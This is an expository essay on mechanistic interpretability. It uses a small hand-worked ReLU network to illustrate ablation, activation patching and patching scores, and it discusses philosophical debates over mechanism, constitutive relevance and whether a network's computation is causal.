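# Causal and mechanistic explanation of neural networks: what it claims and how it can be tested

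## Neural networks, their parts and causal models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers pick out parts of a network and describe what each contributes to some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right capital city. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the aim as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Researchers borrow ideas from neuroscience, the philosophy of science and the formal study of cause and effect.

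### Layers, weights and activations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function arranged in layers. It takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers that a part of the network takes on for a given input are called its activations. In the simplest design, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by coefficients called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a neuron or unit. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations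 vary with the input.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

On the input (3, 1) the two differences are 2 and −2, so h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and the output is 2. On (1, 4) the units are 0 and 3, and the output is 3. Whichever input is larger, one unit equals the difference and the other is zero, so the network computes the absolute difference |x1 − x2|. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the same pair of units in a slightly larger network. A third unit adds the two inputs, and the output layer halves the sum of all three units, which for positive inputs gives the larger of the two numbers. On (3, 1) the output is half of 2 + 0 + 4, or 3.

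Current chatbots run on transformers, which contain many small networks of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. For every position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers. Each layer adds to this list the output of an attention module, which mostly moves information between positions, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at one position. At any depth, the list therefore equals its starting value plus everything the components have written so far. This additive structure makes it natural to ask how much a given component contributed.

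### Directions, features and circuits

Individual neurons are often hard to treat as meaningful parts of a network because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore largely moved from studying neurons to studying directions in activation space. The activations of two hidden units give a point in a plane, and those of a thousand units give a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in this space corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates. In the small network, the sum h1 − h2 is 2 on the input (3, 1) and −3 on (1, 4). It always equals the signed difference x1 − x2, and neither unit gives this value on its own.

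A feature is a part of a network's activations, often a direction, proposed as a unit of its computation. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues made this idea central to a research programme. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of networks, that they correspond to directions, and that similar features appear in different models. The view that directions are the right units is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some representations curve or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also describe the superposition conjecture, that a network may encode many more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate these overlapping features. They are small networks trained to express activations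 as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

Writers disagree about what counts as a feature. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, define features as human-interpretable properties of the input that the model represents internally. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to it. Under this definition, observation alone cannot establish that something is a feature.

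A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections proposed to produce one behaviour. In a well-known example from language models, two attention heads (an attention module has several heads working in parallel) together continue a repeated pattern. As Millière and Buckner explain it, when a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and then "The cat" again, one of the heads locates the word after the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "sat".

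Any claim about a circuit depends on which inputs it covers. In the small network, the path from the inputs through h1 to y is enough to produce the right output whenever x1 is larger than x2, but the circuit for all inputs is the whole network. Barez and colleagues describe some groups that look for the components that sustain a capability across a whole dataset, and others that trace how features interact on a single query.

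A network still needs explaining even when all its weights are known. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, we know every low-level causal fact about a network, since its weights and functions determine everything it does. But this knowledge gives no understanding of the principles at work. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from the same programme as *Zoom In*, compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the Re-description Fallacy, the idea that describing a language model as matrix multiplication or next-word prediction settles what mechanisms it contains. The gap between description and understanding is small for three equations, but it is most of the problem for billions of weights.

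### A network as a causal model

Saying that a part "contributes" to an output seems to be a causal claim, and interpretability researchers have adopted a formal language for such claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives Pearl's definition of a structural causal model. The model has external variables, whose values come from outside it, and a probability distribution over them. It also has internal variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of its direct causes.

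The small network fits this definition. Its external variables are x1 and x2, its internal variables are h1, h2 and y, and its functions are the three equations. The distribution is any collection of inputs one chooses to test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a general feed-forward network in the same way and notes that it has no extra randomness inside it, so the input and any intervention determine every activation. For a language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat the text as the external variable and all the activations and outputs as internal ones. The causal graph is then the graph showing which computations feed into which others. In an ordinary transformer, no arrow runs from a later position in the text to an earlier one.

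McGrath and colleagues are careful to keep this claim modest. They do not say that networks form causal models of the world or reason about causes. A system can have a causal structure without doing either, as a thermostat does.

The equals sign in a causal model has a direction that it lacks in algebra. The equations y = h1 + h2 and h1 = y − h2 are algebraically equivalent but have different causal meanings. Under the first, changing h1 changes y, but forcing y to be 10 leaves h1 unchanged. Forcing a variable to take a value is called an intervention. It overrides whatever normally sets that variable, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Pearl writes the intervention that sets h1 to 0 as do(h1 = 0). *Causality, mediation and time* explains that an intervention removes the arrows pointing into the variable in the graph and changes nothing else, which is why Pearl calls it surgery.

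On the input (3, 1), do(h1 = 0) breaks the link between h1 and the inputs, and the output changes from 2 to 0, which is wrong. In an undisturbed run, h1 is zero only when x1 is no larger than x2, and the output is correct in all those runs. An analyst who only collected such runs might wrongly conclude that the network does not need h1.

Geiger and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which replace the function that computes it. Halving h1 in every run is a soft intervention, and on the input (3, 1) it would reduce the output to 1.

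### Ablation and activation patching

Most experiments in the field use one of two interventions. The first, ablation, removes a part's contribution, much as a neuroscientist might study a brain region through patients in whom it is damaged. The experimenter has to decide what counts as removal. Geiger and colleagues list several practices, including setting activations to zero or to their average over some data, adding random noise, and copying in values from a different input.

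Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Geiger and colleagues prefer the name interchange intervention and propose treating the two terms as synonyms. In Millière and Buckner's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", where it answers "Berlin". The experimenter then runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the France prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that helps produce the answer.

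Patching and the last kind of ablation on the list are mechanically the same operation, but an experimenter ablates a part to remove whatever it was carrying and patches it to put something specific in its place.

Both operations are easy to follow on the small network. The average in the table is over the four inputs (3, 1), (1, 4), (2, 2) and (5, 1), for which h1 is 2, 0, 0 and 4.

| Input | Intervention | h1 | h2 | Output |
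|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | h1 set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | h2 set to zero | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | h1 set to its average | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 4) | none | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | h1 set to zero | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | h1 set to its average | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| (2, 2) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | h1 patched from (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | h1 patched from (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
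| (1, 4) | h2 patched from (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On (1, 4), the network still answers correctly when h1 is set to zero, but not when h1 is set to its average. Both results are valid because the two ablations test different things, so a report on the effect of "ablating h1" is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation and the inputs. Even when done well, ablation can show whether a network uses something but does not characterise how, as Geiger and colleagues observe.

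Patching is just as sensitive to the choice of the second input. Moving h1 from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (2, 2) reproduces the first run's output of 2. Moving it into the run on (1, 4) gives 5, which is not the absolute difference for either input. It also makes both units positive at once, which no ordinary input can do.

Researchers usually turn such results into a score. A standard one for patching, given by Asiaee, divides the change in output that the patch causes by the difference between the two unpatched outputs. Values below 0 are then set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. With (2, 2) as the receiving input, patching h1 scores 2/2 = 1, or full recovery. With (1, 4), it gives (5 − 3)/(2 − 3) = −2, which is set to 0. Patching h2 into (1, 4) gives (0 − 3)/(2 − 3) = 3, which is set to a perfect 1 even though the patch moves the output further from the target of 2. The score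 is a sensible summary when the patch moves the output part of the way towards its target, but it can mislead when the patch overshoots.

An experimenter can intervene on directions as well as on single units. For example, the direction h1 − h2 tracks the signed difference perfectly. Shifting the activations along it from (2, 0) to (1, 1) changes the decoded signed difference from 2 to 0, but the output stays at 2 because the shift raises one unit by as much as it lowers the other. The signed difference is therefore a candidate feature if features only have to be encoded in the activations, but it doesn't meet Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, at least for this output.

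### What, how and in what

Two people can both explain a network correctly and still seem to disagree because they describe it at different levels. The usual way to separate these levels comes from *Vision* (1982), by the vision scientist David Marr, who used a supermarket cash register as an example. The most abstract level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, for instance, the order in which the goods reach the till should not affect the bill. The second level covers how the machine represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to combine them, such as adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The third covers the physical device that carries out the algorithm. Different devices can run the same algorithm, so a child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions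 a noughts-and-crosses player built from a wooden construction toy, which runs a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

For Marr these levels are only loosely coupled, as the small network illustrates. It computes the absolute difference, and its algorithm is to add two one-sided differences. Another network could compute the same function with a single hidden unit, h = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output y = 2h − x1 + x2. This gives 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 on (3, 1) and 0 − 1 + 4 = 3 on (1, 4), and it matches the original network on every other input too. Comparing inputs and outputs therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, but intervening on a hidden unit can. On (3, 1), setting h to zero makes the one-unit network output −2, while setting h1 to zero makes the original output 0.

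Mechanistic interpretability aims at the middle level, as both Geiger and colleagues and Millière and Buckner say. The bottom level is usually the weights and activations rather than the chip, since swapping the chip for another would not change the explanation. Researchers propose an algorithm and try to show that the weights and activations carry it out. One way to make this precise is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model and a detailed one agree under matching interventions. It helps that structural causal models can describe hand-written algorithms as well as networks, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states. Experimenters can also measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which researchers studying brains or economies cannot do.

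The field hopes to explain much larger systems with statements like "Each hidden unit takes a one-sided difference, and the output adds them." Such an explanation raises three questions. The first is whether it is causal, since a network is a piece of mathematics and the chip does the physical work. The second is what would show it to be true, since a different algorithm produces the same outputs and a misleading patch can get a perfect score. The third is what makes it a good explanation, since it summarizes three equations that were already complete and exact.

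## What makes an explanation mechanistic

Philosophers of science had debated mechanisms for two decades before interpretability researchers started to call their work mechanistic. The "new mechanists" among these philosophers hold that scientists often explain a phenomenon by showing how the organised parts of a system produce it. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published an influential statement of this view in 2000, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen followed in 2005, and Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) developed it for neuroscience.

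### Parts, activities and organisation

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich define a mechanism as entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons relay it, and motor neurons and muscles reverse the body. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe this kind of account as "explaining why by explaining how".

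The small network from the previous section fits the definition. The phenomenon is that it outputs the absolute difference |x1 − x2|, the parts are its units, and the activities are taking one-sided differences and adding them. The organisation matters as much as the parts. If the output unit subtracted h2 instead of adding it, both hidden units would do the same thing as before, but the network would compute the signed difference x1 − x2.

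A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver and colleagues deny that there is such a thing as "the mechanism of the worm", and note that people can pick out the working parts of a stopped clock only by thinking of it running. The question "What are the parts of this network?" is therefore incomplete until someone names a behaviour. Hochstein notes in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that the new mechanists allow parts to have blurred boundaries and be spread over several places, and don't require them to have a purpose, so a direction across a thousand hidden units could count as a part.

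### Laws, purposes and correlations

The new mechanists were reacting to an older view that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and earlier conditions. Hochstein lists the standard counterexamples. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, and vice versa, but only the height explains the shadow. A man who takes birth control pills will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Saying that opium always puts people to sleep does not explain why it does.

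Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast mechanistic explanation with three alternatives:

- **Laws.** The law that metals expand when heated covers a hot metal rod. The mechanistic explanation is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing.
- **Purposes.** The statement that the heart exists to pump blood leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping.
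- **Statistics.** Shark attacks may predict ice cream sales, but probably only because hot weather increases both.

All three alternatives apply to the small network. Swapping its inputs never changes its output, which is a kind of law. Its purpose might be to measure how far apart two numbers are. In any sample of inputs, larger gaps between the numbers go with larger outputs. All three statements are also true of the one-unit network, which works differently inside.

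The difference matters in practice. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the image as a phone. A method that highlights influential parts of the image would pick out the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

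Philosophers disagree about whether every good explanation has to be mechanistic. Hochstein reports Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument that some explanations in neuroscience work by showing that a computation is the most efficient solution to a problem, whatever mechanism carries it out. David Kaplan and Craver reply that these explanations are also mechanistic, but abstract.

### Taking a network apart

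Kästner and Crook recommend that AI researchers borrow methods from the life sciences. Researchers would break a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each sub-function to a part of the system (localisation), and then build the system back up from what they have learned (recomposition). Rabiza (2024) adopts the same three steps in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI).

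Both use the same case, a study of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. Chris Olah and colleagues first generated images that strongly activated particular neurons and used them to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. Simple edge filters feed early line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit contains about 50,000 parameters. The researchers also tested a rival hypothesis, that the neurons had merely learned particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves in synthetic images regardless of colour and fill, which was evidence against this hypothesis.

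For the recomposition, one of the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm. The handmade curve detectors responded to the same images much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence that the algorithm is complete enough to detect curves. It doesn't by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because two networks can respond alike but compute their responses differently. The evidence for that claim comes from the connections the researchers traced in the trained network.

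Rabiza considers the objection that a neural network is not a genuine mechanism. Craver's standard requires a complete account of the relevant parts, and describing a network as a series of matrix operations omits the physical machine that runs it. Rabiza answers that such a description is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some structural detail. The omission rarely matters for explaining a classifier's decision, though it can when the speed of the hardware affects the result.

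### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four current uses of the term. The narrow technical use covers only work that finds causal mechanisms linking input to output through the model's internal representations. It excludes findings that an activation merely correlates with some property, and tests that compare only inputs with outputs. The broad technical use covers any research on a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work from a community with roots in AI safety, and the other to interpretability research in general.

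Some researchers want a stricter standard than any of these, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Identifying induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, would not meet it. As Saphra and Wiegreffe explain, one would also need to know how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pair, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Most early work in the field also fails this standard, so the word "mechanistic" in a paper's title is a poor guide to the paper's evidence.

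Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition that depends only on the explanation. It has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A **model-level** explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and sampling rules. In a language model, the network turns text into probabilities for the next token. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning is therefore outside the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this is a limitation, since people deal with whole systems.

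An explanation is **ontic** if the entities it refers to are real. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A **causal-mechanistic** explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.

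An explanation is **falsifiable** if some possible result would count against it. For example, the claim that an attention head copies a token forward is falsifiable if it predicts what ablating the head will do.

The definition assumes that a network has some inner structure for an explanation to get right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and claim that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. A network that learns to generalise develops internal structure. They call the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of that structure the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only matching outputs. The one-unit algorithm is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the small two-unit network because their outputs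 always match. It is not fully explanatorily faithful, because on the input (1, 4) its hidden layer contains only a zero, while the network's contains h2 = 3.

They support the claim with an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue first that networks predict new cases so well that their representations must correspond roughly to structure in the world. They argue second that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and the representations hold up under intervention, it probably matches the ur-explanation.

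The second step is plausible, but it doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. Two different accounts might predict the activations equally well, in which case the argument would favour both. They also grant that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and there may be little explanation to find in such networks.

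Anyone who says that a network "contains" explanations also takes a side in an older dispute over what explanations are. Hochstein describes one camp as holding that the actual warming of the planet explains rising seas. The other camp holds that explanations are answers people give. As Bechtel put it, "mechanisms do not explain themselves". On his view, a network contains a mechanism, and only the researchers have an explanation of it. The choice makes little difference to experiments, because both camps can judge an account by how well it describes the mechanism.

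### Whether there is one correct decomposition

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions the assumption, often implicit in researchers' writing, that a network has one natural set of parts to be found. One of its examples is feature splitting. Depending on the experimenter's settings, a sparse autoencoder divides the same activations into fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones, and there is no principled rule for choosing between them. This looks like a failure if there is one true list of features, but the paper suggests that it may be normal. Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in one mechanism and explain it by the opening of ion channels in another, and neither level is more real than the other. The paper concludes that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding,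 prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

The comparison with biology works best when one description nests inside another, but many disputes about networks concern rival descriptions at the same level. For example, we can describe the small network's hidden layer by its two units, h1 and h2, or by the two directions h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. Both descriptions are complete, since either pair of numbers determines the other. The units better explain how the network computes the difference, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The directions better explain what the output depends on, which is only the sum. This supports the pluralism of Williams and colleagues, but some descriptions are still wrong for every purpose, such as one in which the output depends on h1 − h2.

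### When a part belongs to the mechanism

However a network is divided into parts, only some of them matter for a given behaviour. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its genuine parts constitutive relevance. Craver proposed a test for it called mutual manipulability. A part of a system belongs to the mechanism if changing the part's activity can change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole can change the part's activity. If neither is possible, the part is irrelevant, and if only one is possible, the test is inconclusive.

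Suppose a language model has to continue "ABABA" with "B", and one of its attention heads attends to the token after an earlier "A" and copies it forward. The bottom-up half of the test is to ablate the head and check whether "B" becomes less likely. The top-down half is to have the model continue a repeated pattern and check whether the head starts attending in this way. The top-down half helps distinguish the head from a component that every task relies on. Ablating such a component would also make "B" less likely, but its activity might not change when the model is given a repeated pattern.

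Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the top-down half is incoherent as Craver stated it. Craver took his notion of intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which an intervention on one thing may affect a second thing only by way of the first. But the behaviour of a whole cannot change unless some of its parts change. Anything that changes the whole therefore changes a part as well, and there are three ways this could happen:

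1. The intervention changes the whole, which then changes the part.
2. The intervention changes the part, which then changes the whole.
3. The intervention changes both along separate paths.

The first two treat the whole and its part as cause and effect, which most mechanists reject because a thing cannot cause something it includes. The third breaks Woodward's rule. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch moves the plant and releases potassium in its cells, so it is a common cause of the movement and the release. An intervention that reaches its target along two paths is called fat-handed. If all top-down interventions are fat-handed, nothing can pass the test, and Craver's account implies that mechanisms have no parts.

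The argument does not apply to bottom-up interventions, since a part can change while the whole stays the same. The premise that a whole cannot change unless its parts do holds exactly for neural networks. Once the input and every activation are fixed, so is the output, so nobody can make a model start continuing a pattern while every component behaves as before.

Loosening Woodward's rule to permit fat-handed interventions creates a different problem. If a new prompt affects both the head and the model's behaviour, a correlation between the two could come from the prompt alone. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also require that researchers repeatedly try, and fail, to change the whole without changing the proposed parts. The best explanation of those failures is that the parts make up the whole. But this evidence is inductive, and one counterexample would overturn it.

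### The reply, and what ablation can establish

In a 2021 reply, Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole to change its own part. They treat a mechanism as a process that runs from an input to an output. In a top-down experiment, the researcher sets the starting conditions, then measures both the part and the result. Touching the worm's head causes a neuron to fire, and the firing helps cause the retreat. In each step, an earlier event causes a later one in the ordinary way. On this view, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output.

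Their revised test, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions. Three of them are experiments, and the table shows how they apply to the attention head and to the unit h1.

| Experiment | Attention head: result needed to pass | Unit h1: actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part while the task runs | Ablating the head on "ABABA" makes "B" less likely | On (3, 1), setting h1 to 0 changes the output from 2 to 0 |
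| Stimulate the part directly | Patching the head's activation from "ABABA" into a text with no repetition makes "B" more likely | On (2, 2), setting h1 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 2 |
| Start the task and record the part | Switching from a text with no repetition to "ABABA" makes the head attend to the token after an earlier "A", and the model predicts "B" | Changing the input from (2, 2) to (3, 1) raises h1 from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2 |

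The fourth condition, matching, requires the activity that the researcher produces or suppresses to be of the same kind as the activity recorded during the task, with overlapping values. Overstimulating the worm's touch neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never will, so this effect of overstimulation is not evidence about the retreat. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what counts as the same kind or enough overlap.

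An ablation study alone satisfies neither version of the test. It supplies only the bottom-up half of mutual manipulability, and Baumgartner and Gebharter showed that the top-down half is incoherent. It also supplies only the first row of the table. But a study could satisfy the revised version by adding patching and comparing the head's activity on texts with and without repetition. The form of ablation also matters. Setting h1 to zero meets the matching condition because h1 is often zero in ordinary runs. An attention head may never output exactly zero, in which case it is safer to replace its activation with one from another text.

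However, the matching condition applies to only one part at a time. It doesn't rule out the earlier patch of h1 = 2 into the run on (1, 4), where each unit has a normal value but no input produces the combination.

For the revised test, researchers also have to decide how large an effect must be before a part counts. Suppose the small network had a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), which added a thousandth of its value to the output. On (3, 1) the output would be 2.003, and ablating h3 would reduce it to 2. The unit responds to the input and affects the output, so it lies causally between them, and it would pass every experiment if any change in the output counted. But few people would call it part of the mechanism for absolute differences. Large networks have a great many connections with such small effects.

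Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) disputes that the new test keeps the spirit of the old one. Craver originally aimed to treat constitution as a non-causal relation and to separate a mechanism's parts from everything else. The new test partly gives up the first aim, because it defines a part by its causal relations to an input and an output. This matters less for interpretability researchers, who choose the input, record the output and mostly want to know what happens in between. The h3 example suggests that the second aim is harder for them.

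Craver and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't exclude a part. They give two examples of parts it misses. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle is essential, but it stays the same whether or not anyone pedals, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. A network's fixed weights are similar. The other example is a pair of kidneys. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over and the blood chemistry stays normal, although both had been working. In the same way, an attention head can belong to the mechanism even if ablating it changes nothing.

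## Whether a network's computation is a causal process

Interpretability researchers routinely say that one activation causes another, or that a component causes an answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend this way of talking and treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. We can set out the argument for this view in three premises:

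1. To explain an outcome is to cite what makes a difference to it.
2. A forward pass, meaning one run of a network from input to output, is a structural causal model.
3. Researchers can set the activations in that model from outside.

If all three hold, a correct account of how activations produce an output is a causal explanation in the same sense as an account of how a drug lowers blood pressure, but all three need some revision.

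### Woodward's account of causes and interventions

The argument relies on interventionism, Woodward's theory, from which Craver took his notion of intervention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. A causal explanation therefore has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A wire's charge, unlike its colour, helps explain the strength of the electric field around it, because a different charge would give a different field. Similarly, "y = h1 + h2, with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0" explains why the small network outputs 2 on (3, 1), and implies that the output would have been 1 if h1 had been 1.

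Not every way of changing C is an intervention. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to. Their recovery depends on what the experimenter did, but not on the drug. Woodward rules out such cases with four conditions on an intervention I, which changes X to test whether X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives them in roughly this form:

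1. I alone determines the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

In a patching experiment, X is the patched activation, Y is the output and I is the code that replaces the activation the network computed with a stored value. Replacing the activation satisfies the first condition, but halving it would not, because the halved value would still depend on the input.

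Patching also meets the second condition, as long as the researcher's claim is about the whole activation. Claims about only part of the information in the activation are riskier. Suppose a component carries both a country and the question being asked about it, and a researcher patches its activation from "The capital of France is" into "The longest river in Germany is". If the answer changes, either the country or the question could be responsible. Millière and Buckner avoid this problem in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* by using a pair of prompts that differ only in the country.

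The third condition concerns how the researcher chooses the patch. If someone reads the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match, the dial still predicts storms, although it doesn't cause them. A patching experiment can mislead in the same way if the researcher looks at each input before choosing a value. Suppose the researcher sets h1 in the small network to 0 on (3, 3) and to 2 on (1, 4). The outputs are 0 and 5, so raising h1 by 2 seems to have raised the output by 5, but 3 of the 5 comes from h2. Comparing each patched run with the unpatched run on the same input gives the correct effect of 2.

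The fourth condition holds for separate units, since patching h1 leaves h2 alone. It is much harder to meet for features that overlap.

Woodward also has to say what makes an intervention "possible". Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way. He answers that we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen to the tides if a process changed the pull alone, and that this is enough for the moon to count as a cause of them. Researchers who study networks rarely need this argument, because they can carry out their interventions.

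### Explanations that are not causal

The first premise is too broad, because some explanations do not cite causes. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example that nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, a fact that no intervention could change.

A neural network without hidden units, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, cannot compute the absolute difference |x1 − x2|. Every function f that such a network can compute satisfies f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(1, 1) + f(0, 0), but for the absolute difference the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. This explains why every attempt to train such a network for the task will fail, whatever the data and training method. *Limitative computational explanations* (2023) argues that explanations of why a problem cannot be solved computationally fit neither the mechanistic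 nor the interventionist account.

Rusanen and Lappi, in *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, similarly argue that explanations at Marr's most abstract level track formal dependencies between a task and the information processing it requires. Such explanations can also run from the top down. For example, a scientist may explain why a cluster of nerve cells has a certain wiring by saying that the wiring computes a particular quantity. In *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related argument about efficient coding, comparing explanations of this type to non-causal explanations in physics and biology.

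Geiger and colleagues also list Gualtiero Piccinini among those who deny that computational explanation is causal. It is doubtful that he holds this view, since Rusanen and Lappi, who defend it, treat him as one of their main opponents. He thinks computational explanations describe mechanisms, and he objects to explanations that leave out too much about a mechanism's parts.

Interventionists can accept that non-causal explanations exist. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explores loosening his own criteria to admit them, for example by keeping the what-if questions but no longer requiring the answers to be about interventions. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, argue that his account already covers some non-causal explanations. If so, answering what-if questions is not enough to make an explanation causal. The premise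 should say that explaining an outcome *causally* means citing what would make a difference to it under intervention. This change makes little difference to mechanistic interpretability. Rusanen and Lappi accept that explanations of how processing actually happens in a brain are causal, and they put Marr's algorithmic level on the causal side.

But Woodward classes some explanations as non-causal even though they cite a factor that people can change, because mathematics alone connects that factor to the outcome. The people of Königsberg could have built another bridge, which might have made it possible to cross every bridge exactly once. Mathematics alone, though, determines whether a given layout of bridges allows such a walk. The small network outputs 2 on (3, 1) because 2 + 0 = 2, and this connection also seems to be purely mathematical.

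The difference is that the output unit adds because both of its weights are 1, not because a mathematical truth makes it add. With weights of 1 and −1, it would subtract. How the output depends on h1 and h2 is therefore a contingent fact about this network, and arithmetic only helps us work out its consequences.

### A function, a chip and a graph

A critic could reply that the weights are part of the network's identity, so a network with different weights is a different function, and functions do not cause anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the full trace of a forward pass is a formal proof that f(x) = y. For the input (3, 1), the steps ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and 2 + 0 = 2 prove that f(3, 1) = 2. The lines of a proof follow logically from one another without causing one another.

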